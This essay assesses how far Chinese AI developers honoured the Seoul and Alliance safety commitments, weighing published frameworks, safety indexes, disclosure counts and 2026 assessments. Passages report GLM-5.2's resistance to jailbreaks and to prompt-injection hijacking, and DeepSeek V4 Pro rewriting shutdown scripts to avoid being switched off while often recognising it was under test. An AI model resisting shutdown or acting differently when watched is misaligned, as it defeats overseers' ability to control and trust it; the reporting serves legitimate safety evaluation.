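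Elmgren and colleagues call this version a "second round of commitments" and say that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from it. A reader commenting under their article calls that highly misleading, saying that the new text was a follow-up work plan by the Alliance and that companies had not yet signed it.

CAICT's announcement mostly supports the reader's interpretation. The new text names no companies, so there was no list for DeepSeek to be missing from. CAICT's 2026 report also counts company signatures only for the December 2024 text. That count had risen from 17 to 22, and Concordia AI records the five new signatories as Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin.

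The document consists of seven commitments and is described in its own text as a code of conduct, so the reader is wrong to call it a work plan. CAICT refers to "signing companies" without making clear whether companies would have to sign again. Elmgren and colleagues may have had other evidence that DeepSeek stayed away, but they do not give it. On the published record, DeepSeek's absence is not evidence that it refused to sign or had withdrawn from its earlier promises.

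### Why the thresholds are missing

Singer suggests that Beijing's likely dislike of thresholds may come from its hopes that AI will boost the economy and its worries about lasting damage from a crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. He cites no official who gave this as the reason.

A fair amount of circumstantial evidence supports it. Singer, Elmgren and Guest's 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that safety ranks below economic growth in Chinese policy. The Alliance commitments open with the aim of seizing "this new round of development opportunities". CAICT's 2024 report tells companies that eliminating all risk is neither worth pursuing nor technically possible, which is sensible but reflects the same emphasis on growth.

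Some Chinese institutions do support thresholds, however. According to Elmgren and colleagues, the founding document of the China AI Safety and Development Association calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines for biological weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. Neither document commits a company to withholding a product. This fits a narrower version of Singer's explanation, in which Beijing accepts thresholds in research and diplomacy but has been reluctant to ask companies to commit to them.

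Another possible reason is that the Alliance needed a text that would suit all the signatories, which included telecom operators, a security company and a speech-recognition firm as well as DeepSeek. Data protection and penetration testing apply to all of them, but thresholds for the most dangerous models would have had little relevance to many.

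## What the companies have done since signing

The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one, according to METR's count in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). None of the twelve was Chinese. Zhipu had signed nineteen months earlier. MiniMax and 01.AI signed only three days before the Paris summit opened, so they could hardly have met the deadline, but ten months later METR still listed no framework from either.

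Elmgren and colleagues had already concluded in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. They also called compliance elsewhere patchy, and METR's figures support this. Five of the seventeen non-Chinese signatories, including the French developer Mistral, had published no framework. Some of the twelve published frameworks also omit elements the Seoul text requires. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in only nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight.

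### Grades for Chinese and Western companies

Zhipu still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the index, seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, and the institute averaged their grades. The graders used evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a company survey.

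| Company | Commitments signed | Published framework? | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Overall grade (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seoul | Yes | C+ | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Seoul | Yes | C+ | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Seoul | Yes | C+ | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Seoul | Yes | D+ | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Zhipu | Both | No | F | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | Alliance | No | F | D- | D- (0.87) |
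| xAI | Seoul | Yes | D- | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Alliance | No | F | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Seoul | No | F | F | F (0.33) |

The Chinese companies scored poorly, though xAI and Mistral scored lower than two of them. Zhipu accepted the stricter Seoul terms and Alibaba did not, yet their scores are almost identical, so Zhipu's signature had not led to visibly better practice by June 2026.

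The grades depend on how open companies are as well as how cautious they are, so a company that tests its models thoroughly in private could still get an F. Zhipu answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The reviewers also credited Zhipu with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents. The index does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI, so it cannot show whether either has published a framework since METR's count.

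The leading Western companies, unlike the Chinese signatories, had published rules for stopping. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach if they explain why, but its duty to stop contains no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. METR's count predates at least one of these changes, since it used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and the institute criticises version 3.0.

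### Checking the Alliance promises

Most of the Alliance promises concern companies' internal practices, so outsiders can't easily see whether a safety team has any influence or whether anyone ran a penetration test.

The reader who disputed Elmgren and colleagues' article also wrote that DeepSeek and other major companies disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the commitments, and linked to a CAICT web page. If so, the companies followed up within seven months of signing, which is more than sceptics would expect. But a company's description of its own work is not an independent check, and CAICT is not a neutral publisher, since it drafted the commitments. Such a disclosure could establish that DeepSeek says it red-teams its models, but not how well it does so.

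The Alliance's safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models, could provide firmer evidence. CAICT runs it, and the Alliance helps bring companies in. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, compared three Chinese safety evaluations and judged CAICT's the best for regular updates. The benchmark has included topics such as "appeal for power", but ChinAI points out that CAICT's May 2025 update gave results only for hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Hallucination matters to users, but it has little to do with the severe risks that the summits address.

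#### The SemiAnalysis count

The broadest evidence is a review by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It matched published safety results to 31 specific models, or 3.6% (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026, citing Reuters). Only nine models, or 1.1%, had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813.

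Thorbecke writes that 3.6% of the releases "were accompanied by" a published safety report, which is too generous because 22 of the 31 results came out after the model did.

The 3.6% figure does not measure how often Chinese companies keep their promises. The count starts in 2021, but no Chinese company signed either text until May 2024. Two of the nine developers, Moonshot and StepFun, were not among the Alliance's first signatories or the five that joined later. The Alliance text asks companies to test their models and disclose safety measures, but not to publish test results for each model, so a company that tested in private and published nothing might have kept its word. Nine companies also can't have built 857 frontier models in under six years, so the total must include many small models and variants for which nobody would expect a study of biological weapons.

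A fairer test would look only at major models that signatories released after December 2024, but the reported figures don't separate these. One such model is DeepSeek's V3.2, which came out about a year after the company signed. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found that V3.2's system card (the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards) doesn't mention any safety testing before release. Transformer allowed that DeepSeek might have run tests without disclosing them. Even so, old models and non-signatories can't fully explain SemiAnalysis's low figure.

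### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its overall ability on par with that of an OpenAI model from December 2025. Zhipu had signed both sets of commitments, which were meant to cover releases like this one.

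The safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that were openly about hacking, even when testers used well-known tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks that involved exploiting software flaws and weren't framed as obviously malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. None of the publicly known attacks worked.

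CAISI records that Zhipu had reported no results of its own on cyber abilities, hijacking or safeguards. Zhipu may have run such tests without publishing them, but the first detailed public evidence on these points came from a foreign government at least three weeks after release, when anyone could already download the model.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which put Zhipu on the Entity List, so it is not neutral. But its report includes findings favorable to Zhipu, which makes it more believable. A more serious limitation is that CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers rather than testing Zhipu's online service, where extra filters might apply, while it tested the American models with their makers' filters on. The comparison is therefore a bit unfair to Zhipu's online service, but it is the right one for people who download the weights, who can remove the safeguards anyway.

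### What changed in autumn 2026

Several companies became more careful, or at least more open, between September and November 2026. According to Thorbecke, Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, in stages. A staged release is better than a single release because it gives the developer some chance to find problems before everyone has the model, but it does not replace the framework that Zhipu promised at Seoul.

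#### Tencent

Tencent's 81-page system card for Hy4 includes independent evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. The safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI carried out the evaluations before the model's release (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*).

When Tencent (2026) launched Hy4 on 4 November, it said that the weights and system cards would follow "in the coming days". It released the weights on 20 November, and TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) lists a safety evaluation card among the accompanying materials. Hy4 would probably fail SemiAnalysis's stricter measure, which requires results to be available by launch. But it makes sense to care most about what was public on 20 November, because Tencent could still have changed or withdrawn its online service after launch,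 whereas nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

Tencent also limited the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training to reduce the risk of misuse, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026). For an open-weight model, this is a more durable safeguard than training it to refuse, because users can remove refusals more easily than they can add knowledge the model never had.

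In its launch material for Hy4, Tencent emphasises safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and gives less attention to loss of control. In the press release, it also says that Hy4 is "advancing into the next stage of Recursive Self-Improvement" and has already helped to optimise the training of smaller models.

#### DeepSeek

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess the August version of its flagship, V4 Pro. Under the terms set out in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on them. Concordia AI tested the model for biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation, loss of control and help with cyberattacks.

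The August version was much safer than the April one, and its dangerous abilities were below those of the leading models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. Deliberate attempts to defeat its safeguards produced the worst results, cutting its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. In tests, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without added guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about such numbers because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test.

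DeepSeek deserves credit for paying for such unflattering findings and letting them be published. But Concordia AI published the assessment in late November, about three months after the version it tested came out, so it can't show that DeepSeek kept its promise to red-team before release. Stan notes that the American research group FAR.AI had found V4 Pro's safeguards brittle in high-risk areas before the assessment warned about them.

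#### Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance

Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article, summarises a South China Morning Post report that links this step and Tencent's to several hacking incidents. According to Thorbecke, Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed. Keeping that version closed prevents dangerous abilities from circulating freely, but it also gives Alibaba something to sell, so it is weak evidence of caution.

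ByteDance set up a new safety department, which Concordia AI noted in its newsletter of 15 October. ByteDance's cloud business had promised a specialist safety team almost two years earlier. It may well have had one already, so the new department may be a reorganisation or an expansion.

### Pledges, regulation or market pressure

The pledges don't explain these changes well. Most of the companies signed in December 2024, but the visible improvement came in autumn 2026, and in between DeepSeek said nothing about testing V3.2. The companies' behaviour also didn't closely track what they had signed. Moonshot had signed neither text and still cut its model's hacking ability. Tencent and DeepSeek brought in outside evaluators, which the Alliance text did not specifically require, while Zhipu had not published the one document it had clearly promised. The pledges may still have helped in ways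 outsiders can't see, for example by giving safety staff something to cite when arguing with their managers.

Binding Chinese regulation has had a clearer effect on the companies than any voluntary pledge. In April 2026, regulators issued rules on chatbots that take on a personality, requiring platforms whose chatbots have more than 100,000 monthly users to submit a security assessment. The newsletter AI Under Heaven reports that before the rules came into force on 15 July, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all shut down the feature that let users create such chatbots.

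Regulators were also turning their attention to frontier risks just before the companies did. According to headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter, China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and biological risks by 10 September, and Beijing published its revised safety framework later that month. A company that expected a law covering the whole life cycle of AI would have reason to prepare its tests early. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers attribute the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to China's regulatory environment and criticise the companies for "passive deference" to it.

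But regulation and the pledges are hard to separate cleanly, because some of the same people work on both. In 2026 a new AI safety standards group held its first meeting, with Wei Kai of CAICT among its vice-chairs, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The group's chair, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". If the group turns red-teaming before release into a standard, the Alliance pledge will have been a first draft of it, much as Singer predicted, but the record does not yet establish this.

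Market and reputational pressure best explains the cuts to hacking ability. A signatory and a non-signatory both made these cuts, which followed hacking incidents and addressed only that danger. Foreign customers and regulators may matter too. DeepSeek's assessment uses the phrase "systemic risk", which is also the European Union's term for the dangers of the most capable models. Concordia AI says the European AI Office selected it for a workshop on outside evaluators. DeepSeek has not said whether it had Europe in mind.

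These explanations lead to different predictions. If incidents and bad publicity drove the autumn changes, companies may do less once attention moves on, and they will concentrate on whichever risk was last in the news. If the companies were preparing for regulation, testing should become routine and spread to companies that have signed nothing. A framework from Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI, with thresholds and a rule for stopping, would be the best evidence that signing the Seoul commitments had an effect, since Chinese law does not appear to hold them to that promise.
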